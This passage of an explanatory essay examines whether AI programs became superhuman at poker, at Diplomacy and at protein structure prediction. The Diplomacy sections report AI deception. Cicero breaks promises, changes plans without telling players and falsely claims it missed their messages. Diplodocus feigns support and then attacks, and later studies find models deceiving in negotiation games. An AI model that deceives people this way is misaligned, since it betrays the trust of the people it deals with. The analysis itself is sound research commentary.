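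The Pluribus result is less secure. All 13 professionals had won more than $1 million at poker, but the 95 per cent interval around Pluribus's win rate of 48 runs from about −1 to 97. The paper's one-tailed test gives a p-value of 0.028. The second experiment also favours Pluribus, with a p-value of 0.014, although Ferguson's individual loss could easily have been chance. If Pluribus had no edge, results this good across the two experiments would occur about once in 500 tries.

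Even this much certainty depended on a statistical method called AIVAT, which corrects each result for lucky cards and for the program's own random choices without favouring either side on average. Provost and colleagues say it cuts the standard deviation about threefold, which improves precision as much as playing ten times as many hands. Without that reduction, the standard error for the first Pluribus experiment would have been around 75, well above the win.

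Pluribus needed little computing. Its blueprint strategy took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about $144 in rented cloud time. It then played on two ordinary processors. Libratus had needed more than 15 million core-hours, according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). Beating people at poker therefore did not require massive hardware, at least once researchers had found the right algorithm.

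### Why six players are different

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player loses by leaving the equilibrium goes to the other. With a third player, one player's bad call can cost a second player money and enrich the third, so following an equilibrium strategy no longer protects anyone from losing.

The players might not even be following the same equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player independently picks an equilibrium and takes a spot in it, the players will probably not be evenly spaced. Diplomacy, whose programs use related methods, has the same difficulty and also involves bargaining.

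With six players, CFR still guarantees that average regret shrinks towards zero, and it discards actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. But there is no proof that Pluribus will not lose. Brown and Sandholm accept this and aim instead to beat elite professionals consistently. The claim that Pluribus is superhuman at six-player poker therefore rests on 20,000 hands against 15 people. The first experiment was a fair test because players kept the same aliases for its 12 days, so the professionals could study each opponent's habits. A longer and more determined attack might still expose a weakness.

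Libratus has more theory behind it, though nobody could measure its exploitability in the full game. While the specialists looked for weaknesses in its strategy, Libratus fixed some of them during the match. Each night, it computed better responses to about three of the bet sizes its opponents had used most in the first betting round.

### A small edge, and no reading of opponents

Libratus won an average of $14.70 a hand with a big blind of $100. The reported p-value implies a standard deviation of about $1,400 per hand. On those figures, Libratus would be ahead only about 54 per cent of the time after 100 hands and about 85 per cent of the time after 10,000. In chess, by contrast, an 800-point Elo gap would normally be obvious within a couple of games.

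The programs' edge is still large by poker's standards. Provost and colleagues put a strong professional's usual win rate at about 50 mbb/hand. Libratus won at almost three times that rate against specialists in two-player poker, and Pluribus won at about 50 mbb/hand at a table of elite players.

Neither program tried to exploit the habits of particular opponents, which is a large part of poker as people play it. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy regardless of its opponents' tendencies. Libratus used its opponents' bets mainly to decide which parts of its own strategy to improve, and the improvements were meant to work against anyone. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for avoiding exploitation: it exposes the exploiter to counter-attack, and existing methods need far more hands than a person does to learn an opponent's habits. Both programs faced professionals, who make few gross errors,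 so the matches do not show whether either would take as much money from beginners as a good professional would. I expect some professionals would take more, for the reason the one-bet table gives.

### Language models at the poker table

General language models contain a lot of information about poker strategy, but they have played the game badly. Provost and colleagues work for a company whose solver is a study tool for professional players. They had 14 models each play 5,000 heads-up hands against the company's program, and every model lost. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/hand, give or take 30. GPT-4o lost about 650, roughly what a player would lose by folding every hand.

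Some of the losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2 per cent of the time, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. More fundamentally, the models reasoned about the hand they held and not about all the hands they could have held in the same position. Facing an opening raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best cards, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. The test probably understates this weakness, because the company's program does not adapt to its opponents and so never exploits a player who makes a particular play too often or too rarely.

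Li and colleagues tested newer models against the same program in April and May 2026. GPT-5.5 lost 132 mbb/hand unaided. When they added software that describes each situation, retrieves advice written by expert players and narrows the choice of actions, the loss fell to 57, give or take 21. The same software also lost 132 when it ran without a language model and always took the first action on its list. The expert rules and the model's judgement evidently each added something the other lacked.

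GPT-5.5's unaided loss is close to the 147 mbb/hand that the four specialists lost to Libratus, but this doesn't show that it plays at their level, because it faced a different program and Libratus fixed weaknesses in its own play overnight. Progress has been fast, though. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb/hand on the same test as GPT-5.5, and models released since GPT-5.5 may do considerably better.

Almost any model can look good or bad over a small sample of hands. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports matches of only 100 hands against Slumbot, an older poker program. Qwen3-4B, a very small model, won an average of 1.5 big blinds a hand, ten times Libratus's margin over the specialists, while GPT-5 lost an average of 0.7. If hands varied as much as in the Libratus match, each average has a standard error of about 1.4 big blinds, so the difference is very weak evidence that Qwen3-4B plays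 better.

A language model can also write a poker program instead of playing itself. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write such programs and entered them in six-player tournaments, where Claude 4 Sonnet's programs ranked first. The programs played only one another, so the results don't show whether any of them was superhuman. But Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for the main parts of Pluribus, and its blueprint cost only about $144 to compute, so a language model may reach superhuman poker more easily by writing a specialised program than by learning to play unaided.

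## Did a machine become superhuman at Diplomacy?

Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy at a strong human level. It learned from human games as well as from self-play, because self-play alone is not enough in a game where players need one another's help and a program's partners are people. Self-play had been enough for Pluribus to win at six-player poker, although no theorem guaranteed that it would be.

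### Promises nobody has to keep

In Diplomacy, all armies and fleets are equally strong, so a unit can dislodge another only with the support of a third. The supporting unit may belong to another player, and much of the private bargaining before each turn's orders is about such support.

No rule binds a player to a promise. If Austria agrees to support an Italian army into a Turkish province, Italy learns whether the support is coming only when all seven players reveal their orders. Austria may instead have sent the promised unit into a province that Italy left empty. But a player who trusts nobody gets little support, so everyone has to guess which promises the others will find worth keeping.

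### Why practising against copies fails

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced Cicero in December 2022 in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. The paper explains that the guarantee that self-play can approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games does not extend to games that involve cooperation with people, however long the program trains.

A program that trains against copies of itself can settle on conventions that people don't share. Suppose the copies come to treat a fleet on a neighbour's border as an offer of alliance. Every copy understands the signal, so the habit works in training and further training strengthens it, but a human neighbour would see the fleet and prepare for war.

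In earlier research, negotiating programs that trained with each other did well at their task but began using language that people could not interpret. One self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but performed poorly in games with several people, even without conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that Pluribus may have avoided this problem because poker gives players few chances to cooperate.

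### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Meta's researchers had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy.net. About 40,000 of them included conversations, with nearly 13 million messages in all. The researchers used these to train a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and they combined it with a separate planning system. During a negotiation, Cicero worked roughly as follows:

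1. A model trained to imitate people estimated how likely each player was to give each possible set of orders, given the board and that player's conversation with Cicero.
2. A planning algorithm adjusted the estimates for self-interest, making orders more likely if they would help the player who gave them.
3. Cicero chose the orders that did best against these predictions, with a small penalty for orders that a person would be unlikely to give after the same conversation.
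4. For the player it was about to write to, it considered the orders that player might plausibly give and picked the ones most useful to Cicero. These and its own orders formed the *intent* of the message.
5. The language model wrote candidate messages to match the intent.
6. Filters removed unsuitable candidates. Sometimes none survived, and Cicero sent nothing.

Cicero recalculated its intents every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest plan.

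The planning algorithm, piKL, assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as people usually do. It looks for a strategy π that maximises

expected value − λ × D(π, τ)

where τ is the imitation model's prediction and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from it. In each round of the calculation, an action a gets a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

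where Q(a) is the action's expected value against the other players' predicted strategies. The algorithm averages the results over many rounds, much as CFR does in poker.

Suppose, as an invented example, that England has promised France that it will withdraw a fleet. The imitation model gives withdrawal a probability of 80 per cent and attack 20 per cent. Attacking is worth 0.25 of the game to England and withdrawing 0.20. If λ is 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises from 20 to 29 per cent. If λ is 0.01, it rises to 97 per cent. The larger λ is, the more weight the calculation gives to how people usually behave, relative to what they stand to gain. A promise changed τ, and the calculation discounted the promise if the player stood to gain by breaking it. Cicero did not separately judge whether a message was a lie.

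Meta used the same kind of penalty during self-play so that Cicero's estimates of who was winning would not depend on conventions that only copies of Cicero followed.

To teach the language model to follow intents, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the plans behind them. The orders players eventually gave were a poor guide, since people lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore used exchanges that appeared truthful to train another model to predict what the two players would do if the conversation ended at a given message. On a small test, its labels matched the messages 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

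Diplomacy experts then rated messages in 126 situations. They judged that 93 per cent of the messages from Cicero's model were consistent with the plan, compared with 76 per cent of those from a plain language model. The filters removed some of the remaining errors. One group of classifiers caught 83 per cent of nonsensical messages in a test, and another filter caught 65 per cent of messages that contradicted the intent. A third estimated how each message would affect Cicero's prospects and blocked harmful ones, such as those that would warn a victim of an attack.

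### The league results

Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Each negotiation period lasted five minutes, so a game could finish within two hours. Players couldn't see one another's usernames, and nobody told them when a game included a program, although the website had notified users that it took part in AI research. One player mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread.

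Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, and its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. If the seven scores in each game add up to 100 per cent, as these figures suggest, an equal share would be 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

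Forty games are enough to suggest that Cicero was better than the average league player. If every game had been scored all or nothing, the standard error on its average would be about 7 percentage points, and real scores vary less. But forty games are too few to rank Cicero against the strongest players, and the league was not a world championship. The short negotiations may also have helped Cicero. It sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans or misread the board, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players overlooked these mistakes partly because they were in a hurry. The paper's title claims "human-level play", which is what the results support.

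### Diplomacy without negotiation

The case for superhuman play is stronger in *no-press* or *gunboat* Diplomacy, where players cannot send messages. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, a program that combined self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Two versions of it played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every other participant who had played more than two games, and an Elo model ranked them first and third.

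*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls both Diplodocus and Cicero superhuman. The claim is plausible for Diplodocus but stronger than the league evidence supports for Cicero. The paper also reports the experience of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. As Germany, traditionally a land power, Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. The plan depended on France not attacking, and most people playing France held back because a German navy didn't seem to threaten them. As England, Diplodocus once gave up its whole homeland, later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position.

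Trust and betrayal remain part of Diplomacy even when players cannot send messages. In one game, Zijlstra played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. After moving into Austrian territory early on, Diplodocus repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's, although this had no tactical use. When he took the orders as an offer to work together and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

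Zijlstra has since borrowed some of these ideas. When attacked, he now tries to take easily defended areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia before protecting his home territory, and this helped him match Diplodocus for much of one tournament. He suspects that Diplodocus's German opening would raise an experienced player's average score too, but he avoids it because it could ruin a game he would otherwise do well in.

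### Tactics or persuasion?

If Diplodocus could do so well without talking to other players, Cicero's success may have owed little to its conversation. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested this in two ways in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024).

In the first experiment, Cicero played 180 games with itself. Three of the seven copies in each game could communicate, using ordinary language, messages limited to game actions, or random messages from old games. Copies using the best form of communication gained only 0.2 more supply centres than copies sending random messages, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 supply centres. Conversation evidently did little for Cicero among its own copies, which already predict one another well. Human players might react differently to a neighbour who writes nonsense.

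For the second experiment, the researchers recruited human players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Negotiation periods lasted ten minutes, and the human players knew that programs were taking part.

Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They occupied 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally good, and the chance of their winning 20 or more would have been about one in a hundred. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers. It averaged 7.9 to the human players' 1.0 as Austria, but only 4.1 to their 3.9 as Italy. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero has superhuman strategy. The results do favour Cicero, but several copies played at the same table, and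 their shared habits may have helped them.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and took Cicero's from its internal record. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. A *broken commitment* was a move that a player agreed to make but did not order.

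| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Part of that gap may be due to distrust of machines, since the players were fairly good at telling which opponents were programs. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, they scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. They also marked about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to other people. A fairer test of Cicero's persuasiveness would have hidden which players were programs, as the original league did.

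### Did Cicero deceive people?

The players in Wongkamjan and colleagues' study suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people. Yet Cicero appeared to break its commitments less often than people did. That measure is rough, because only about half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were real, and it missed vague promises such as an agreement to form an alliance. The players' suspicions were no more reliable, since they spotted only five of the 45 lies that people told one another.

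Meta's researchers describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. But in a short news article, *AI Agents Deceived Players to Reach Diplomacy Top 10%*, Cross (2026) accuses it of making promises it never intended to keep and breaking alliances when this was tactically best.

Cicero's design explains why both descriptions can seem right. Its messages about the current turn matched the orders it planned to give when it sent them, but it could change the plan later in the negotiation without telling the other player. The penalty for departing from what a person would do after the same conversation was also very small (λ = 0.003). If values run from 0 to 1, and the imitation model gives keeping a promise four times the probability of breaking it, then breaking it adds a penalty of only 0.003 × ln 4, or about 0.004. A gain of half a percentage point in the expected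 result would outweigh that.

Cicero's promises about later turns reflected its planning even less. The planning system chose intents only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people supplied the intents for future turns. So when Cicero proposed a lasting alliance, it had no long-term plan of its own to describe.

Zijlstra describes another kind of deception in *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero was about to do something another player would resent, the filters rejected every honest message, so it stayed silent. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time. Players usually accepted the excuse, unless Cicero had already used it on them. Zijlstra presumes Cicero learned the phrase from people who had used it after being silent. The excuse was false, but it wasn't about a move, so a check against planned moves could not catch it. On this evidence,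 Meta's claim holds up fairly well for promises about the current turn and poorly for what Cicero wrote about itself.

### General language models at the table

Cicero needed a large archive of Diplomacy games and a purpose-built planner. General language models can now attempt the game without either, though it was recently very hard for them. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal version. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiation, without special training, and found that larger models did best. *DipLLM* (2025) instead fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to play the version without messages, choosing a power's orders one unit at a time.

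Every, a media company, also ran Diplomacy games among a dozen models to see whether they would keep their word. The models played one another, so the games cannot measure how well they would do against good human players.

Tests in other games suggest that newer models readily use deception. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) studied people and models in a game of negotiation and conquest. Judging by the models' private reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a deceptive message in 31 per cent of its negotiations, and the study's standard agents in 20 per cent. There is no comparable figure for people because their private reasoning was unavailable, but they kept their agreements less often than the models did. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had current models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which a secret team tries to avoid exposure. He saw them carry out and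 uncover elaborate joint bluffs, though their ability to plan over a long game was still limited.

### Predicting people and persuading them

Cicero's strength came from a real social skill as well as calculation. Its planner depended on predicting which offers a person would accept and which promises that person would break, whereas a chess program can beat humans without modeling how they usually play. Cicero learned to predict people well enough to beat most of its opponents.

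Cicero was worse than the human players at persuading people to change their plans. One likely reason is that it evaluated a message by its effect on the current turn's orders and did not consider how the message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. A human player may give up a province now to earn an ally's trust for later. Later systems need not share Cicero's design, so its weakness at persuasion is poor evidence for a lasting human advantage, such as Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

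## In what sense does AlphaFold surpass scientists, and what did it change in biology?

The useful comparison for AlphaFold is with laboratory measurement because, unlike the game programs, it has no human players to beat. Laboratories also supplied the examples it learned from.

### A cheap sequence and an expensive shape

A protein's shape largely determines what it can do, including which other molecules it can bind. Biologists can read its amino acid sequence from DNA quickly and cheaply, but measuring its shape is slow and expensive. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost at around $100,000 or more per structure. Since the 1970s, laboratories have determined the shapes of about 130,000 distinct proteins, less than 0.1 per cent of those with known sequences.

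A computer can't try every shape a protein could take. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, trying them all would take 10^34 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.

Every two years since 1994, research groups have tested their prediction methods in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve, and release only the sequences, as CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026) explains. Groups submit predictions over the summer, and independent assessors then compare them with the measured structures, which nobody had published when the predictions were due.

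CASP's best-known score is the *global distance test* (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted chain over the measured one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score is the average of the four percentages, as *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* sets out:

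GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If 70 per cent of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 85 per cent within 2 Å, 95 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 87.5. CASP's assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy.

### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold in 2018 and a completely redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, in 2020. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how the redesigned version works:

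1. The program searches databases for related sequences, mostly versions of the same protein in other organisms. It lines them up in a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. It can also use measured structures of related proteins, but it does nearly as well without them.
2. A neural network looks for positions that change together across the table. Imagine that position 12 usually holds a positively charged amino acid and position 80 a negative one, but that in some species the charges are the other way round. A change at only one position would have made the two repel each other and perhaps damaged the protein. Positions that *co-evolve* like this probably touch in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.
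3. The network keeps a second table, with an entry for every pair of positions, that describes how the two relate in space. Over 48 rounds of processing, each table updates the other. The pairs also have to be consistent: if A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. The network therefore adjusts each pair using the triangles it forms with other positions.
4. A *structure module* turns the pair table into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. The pieces can come apart while this is happening, which allows the module to refine every part of the protein at once.
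5. The program feeds the result back through the whole network several times.
6. For each amino acid, it gives a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurately it has placed that amino acid relative to its neighbours.

Jumper and colleagues extracted a structure after each round to see how the prediction develops. For some proteins, the network had the final shape within the first few rounds. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the pieces through nearly all the rounds.

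DeepMind trained the network on protein structures that laboratories had released through the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, by April 2018. Training reduced the distances between the predicted and measured positions of atoms. DeepMind also hid some of the amino acids in the table of related sequences and had the network fill them in, which encouraged it to learn how positions in the sequences vary together.

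DeepMind then used the trained network to predict structures for about 356,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of three-quarters predicted and one-quarter measured structures. This improved accuracy considerably. The method looks a little like AlphaZero's self-play, but the rules of a game determine who won, while checking a predicted structure requires an experiment.

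### The result in 2020

AlphaFold 2's median error at CASP14, the 2020 round, was 0.96 Å (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16 Å), and the next best group's was 2.8 Å (2.7 to 4.0 Å). Jumper and colleagues calculated these figures from 87 *domains*, which are sections of a protein that fold as units. When they included the atoms in the side chains, which branch off the protein's backbone, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å.

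This measure slightly understates the error because it leaves out the worst-placed 5 per cent of amino acids in each structure. Some of those reflect flaws in the experiment, but others are real mistakes in the prediction. The result also held up outside the competition, with a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative in the training data. These were whole chains, which are harder to predict than single domains because the program also has to arrange the domains correctly.

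Progress before AlphaFold had been slow. Hill and Stein report that the winning group's average GDT rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90.

### The right comparison

The earlier scores of around 40 that AlphaFold passed belonged mostly to other computer methods, so they should not be read as the human level. Some CASP entrants are automatic servers, and others are teams of experts who use software but also apply their own judgement. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), written by CASP's organisers, reports that the expert teams did better than the servers for much of CASP's history. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007), an introduction to the seventh round, reports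 that the servers were already catching up by then.

AlphaFold 2 beat both the automatic and the human-assisted entries in 2020, as *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21* notes. This is the closest it came to defeating human opponents, who were also using computers. In CASP's ranking for that year, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 points and the second group scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Those points add up how far each group was above the average entry, so, like Elo ratings, they compare competitors with one another and don't measure how close anyone came to the right structure.

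Laboratory measurement is a better benchmark, but AlphaFold can't outscore it in CASP, because CASP scores predictions against measured structures. Predictions can still reveal mistakes in those structures. At CASP16, in 2024, an assessor compared predictions with the raw experimental data and suggested possible improvements to three measured structures.

AlphaFold is therefore superhuman in that it can replace some experiments. Once the database search is done, it predicts the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor, and DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. By Hill and Stein's count, laboratories deposited about 8,500 protein structures a year from 2017 to early 2024, and at that rate they would need more than 20,000 years to produce 200 million. Most of AlphaFold's predictions are therefore for proteins whose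 structures nobody would have determined by experiment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that even for human proteins, experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids.

AlphaFold could not have done this without earlier experiments. It built on decades of measured structures, as the biologist Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go*. Since the 1990s, researchers have had to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank to publish papers about them. Solving the archive's 130,000 distinct proteins at $100,000 each would cost about $13 billion.

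RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, also folds into complicated shapes, but far fewer structures have been measured for RNA than for proteins. At CASP16, deep learning methods predicted RNA structures no better than traditional methods did, and both did very badly when there was no related structure to copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is the shortage of measured structures. They can't be sure, because RNA also folds through different interactions, which may be harder to predict.

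### Where the predictions fail

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) argue in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* that predictions speed up experiments but don't replace them. They compared about 100 predictions with measured structures. Even among the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence, about 10 per cent were meaningfully out of position, according to Hill and Stein's summary.

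The confidence score is right on average. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 protein chains and found that

actual accuracy ≈ 0.997 × confidence − 1.17

so a protein with an average confidence of 90 can expect an accuracy of about 88.6 on the same scale. But the correlation is 0.76, which means that confidence accounts for only about 58 per cent of the variation in accuracy between proteins. An average is also little help to a chemist who is designing a drug to fit one small pocket, because a single misplaced amino acid in the pocket can matter more than hundreds of correct ones elsewhere.

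AlphaFold 2 also becomes much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. When DeepMind removed two large sequence databases and repeated the CASP14 predictions, average accuracy fell by 6.1 GDT points. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few.

By 2024 most CASP entrants were building on AlphaFold 2 or on AlphaFold 3, a newer version that can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found large differences between tasks at CASP16:

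| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Most were as close to the measured structure as experimental error allows |
| Protein complexes | Median score for contacts between chains was about 0.8 out of 1 |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight targets |
| Position of small molecules | AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 Å |
| Strength of binding | Rank correlation with measurements was 0.42 |
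| RNA with no known relative | Almost all predictions were poor |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | One previously unseen shape predicted accurately, out of ten targets |

For single proteins, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that the entrants did not miss the overall fold of any target. Complexes are harder, and *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30 per cent of them were highly challenging, especially those involving antibodies, and that each group got only about a quarter of these right. Antibodies are difficult partly because AlphaFold relies on co-evolution, and an antibody has no long evolutionary history with the molecule it binds.

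Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and some have long stretches with no stable shape. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, so it tends to predict the shape most likely to appear there. In CASP16, the organisers also asked entrants to predict the whole range of shapes taken by a flexible link of six amino acids between two domains. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of measurement used to check them. The organisers caution that they had few targets with changing shapes, but nothing in the results suggests that predicting such shapes is nearly solved.

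*Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) lists the effects of mutations among the problems that remain difficult. The design of AlphaFold 2 probably explains why. If a mutation changes one amino acid, the program still finds almost the same table of related sequences, so it may predict almost the same shape, even if the mutation would cause the real protein to unfold.

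Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a protein. Researchers usually count a prediction as successful if it places the molecule within 2.5 Å of its measured position. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think chemists deciding what to make next would want 1 Å, and only about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions were that accurate. The test was also fairly easy, since its proteins were well-known drug targets and the archive already contained structures of similar molecules bound to them.

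Predicting how strongly a molecule binds went worse. A rank correlation of 0.42 means that a method would put two molecules in the right order about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a second round, the organisers gave entrants the measured structures of the bound molecules, and the predictions did not improve, so even perfect structure predictions would not have helped these entrants rank the molecules by binding strength.

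### What has happened since

Accuracy on single proteins improved slightly from 2020 to 2022 and hardly at all from 2022 to 2024, even though AlphaFold 3 came out in that time. The methods may still be improving, but CASP can't detect gains once predictions are within experimental error. The best individual entrant on single proteins in 2024 was an automatic server that put more effort into collecting related sequences. It beat AlphaFold 3 mainly by making fewer bad predictions.

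The organisers designed CASP17 (2026) around areas where deep learning was still failing, including antibodies, RNA, molecules that change shape and proteins with few known relatives. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best candidate. That approach fits the evidence from CASP16, where at least one group found a good answer for most small molecules but no single method found them all. The rankings compare teams only with each other, so they don't measure how much closer anyone has come to experimental accuracy on the hard categories.

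Other groups have taken over much of the work from DeepMind. Callaway and Naddaf (*New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, May 2026) reported that the makers of ESMFold2, an open-source program, had used it to build a much larger atlas of predicted structures than AlphaFold's. Randolph (*Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, August 2026) reported that DeepMind had disbanded the AlphaFold team, and that scientists were not alarmed because AlphaFold had largely done what it was built to do.

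General-purpose AI models can now predict some protein structures too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested coding agents, language models that write and run programs, with a fixed time limit per protein. They did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, which AlphaFold's confidence score does well. Anthropic and OpenAI have published stronger results with their general models. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, attributes such successes to memory, since the models seem to have been trained on a great deal of biological data. If so, the drop in Zheng's test suggests that the agents' memory is a poor substitute for searching databases.

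### How structural biologists adapted

Hill and Stein looked at 61,638 experimental structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found no decline after July 2021, when DeepMind released AlphaFold and its first 365,000 or so predictions. If AlphaFold had simply replaced experiments, laboratories should have begun to solve fewer structures. Scientists were not just finishing old projects, because by early 2024 more than 60 per cent of new deposits used data collected after the release. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing experimental structures at about the same rate as before.

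Habit may be one reason biologists still determine protein structures by experiment. Hill and Stein note that experts, many of them with permanent posts, may prefer to keep doing the work they were trained to do, even if the results are worth less than before. In *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, Read, Baker and colleagues (2023) argue that biology still needs experiments, though as crystallographers they have a professional interest in that conclusion. But habit alone does not explain why editors of leading journals still want the results, and the errors that Terwilliger and colleagues found give biologists a good reason to keep checking AlphaFold's predictions.

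AlphaFold changed how researchers determine protein structures by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays through it. The detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not their *phase*, which is how their peaks and troughs line up, and researchers need both to work out where the atoms are. The usual solution, *molecular replacement*, fills in the missing phases by starting from the structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, somebody had to have solved that similar structure already.

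Crystallographers can now use a predicted structure as the starting model for molecular replacement. Among proteins with no similar structure in the archive, just under half of crystallography projects used this method before AlphaFold's release, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions made up more than half of the starting models reported for proteins without a similar structure, compared with about 10 per cent for proteins with one. The timing and the difference between the two groups strongly suggest that AlphaFold caused the rise. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which predictions worked after every starting model from the archive had failed.

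Many biology graduate students around the world now learn to use AlphaFold as a standard tool, according to Fortune (2025).

### Do biologists produce more, or study different things?

*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than a comparison group of structural biologists. The proteins they solved were also less similar to those already in the archive. The lab acknowledges in *Impacts of AI in Science* that Google DeepMind supported the work, but says it kept full control of the method, analysis and report. Google DeepMind (2025) has since cited the study as an independent analysis.

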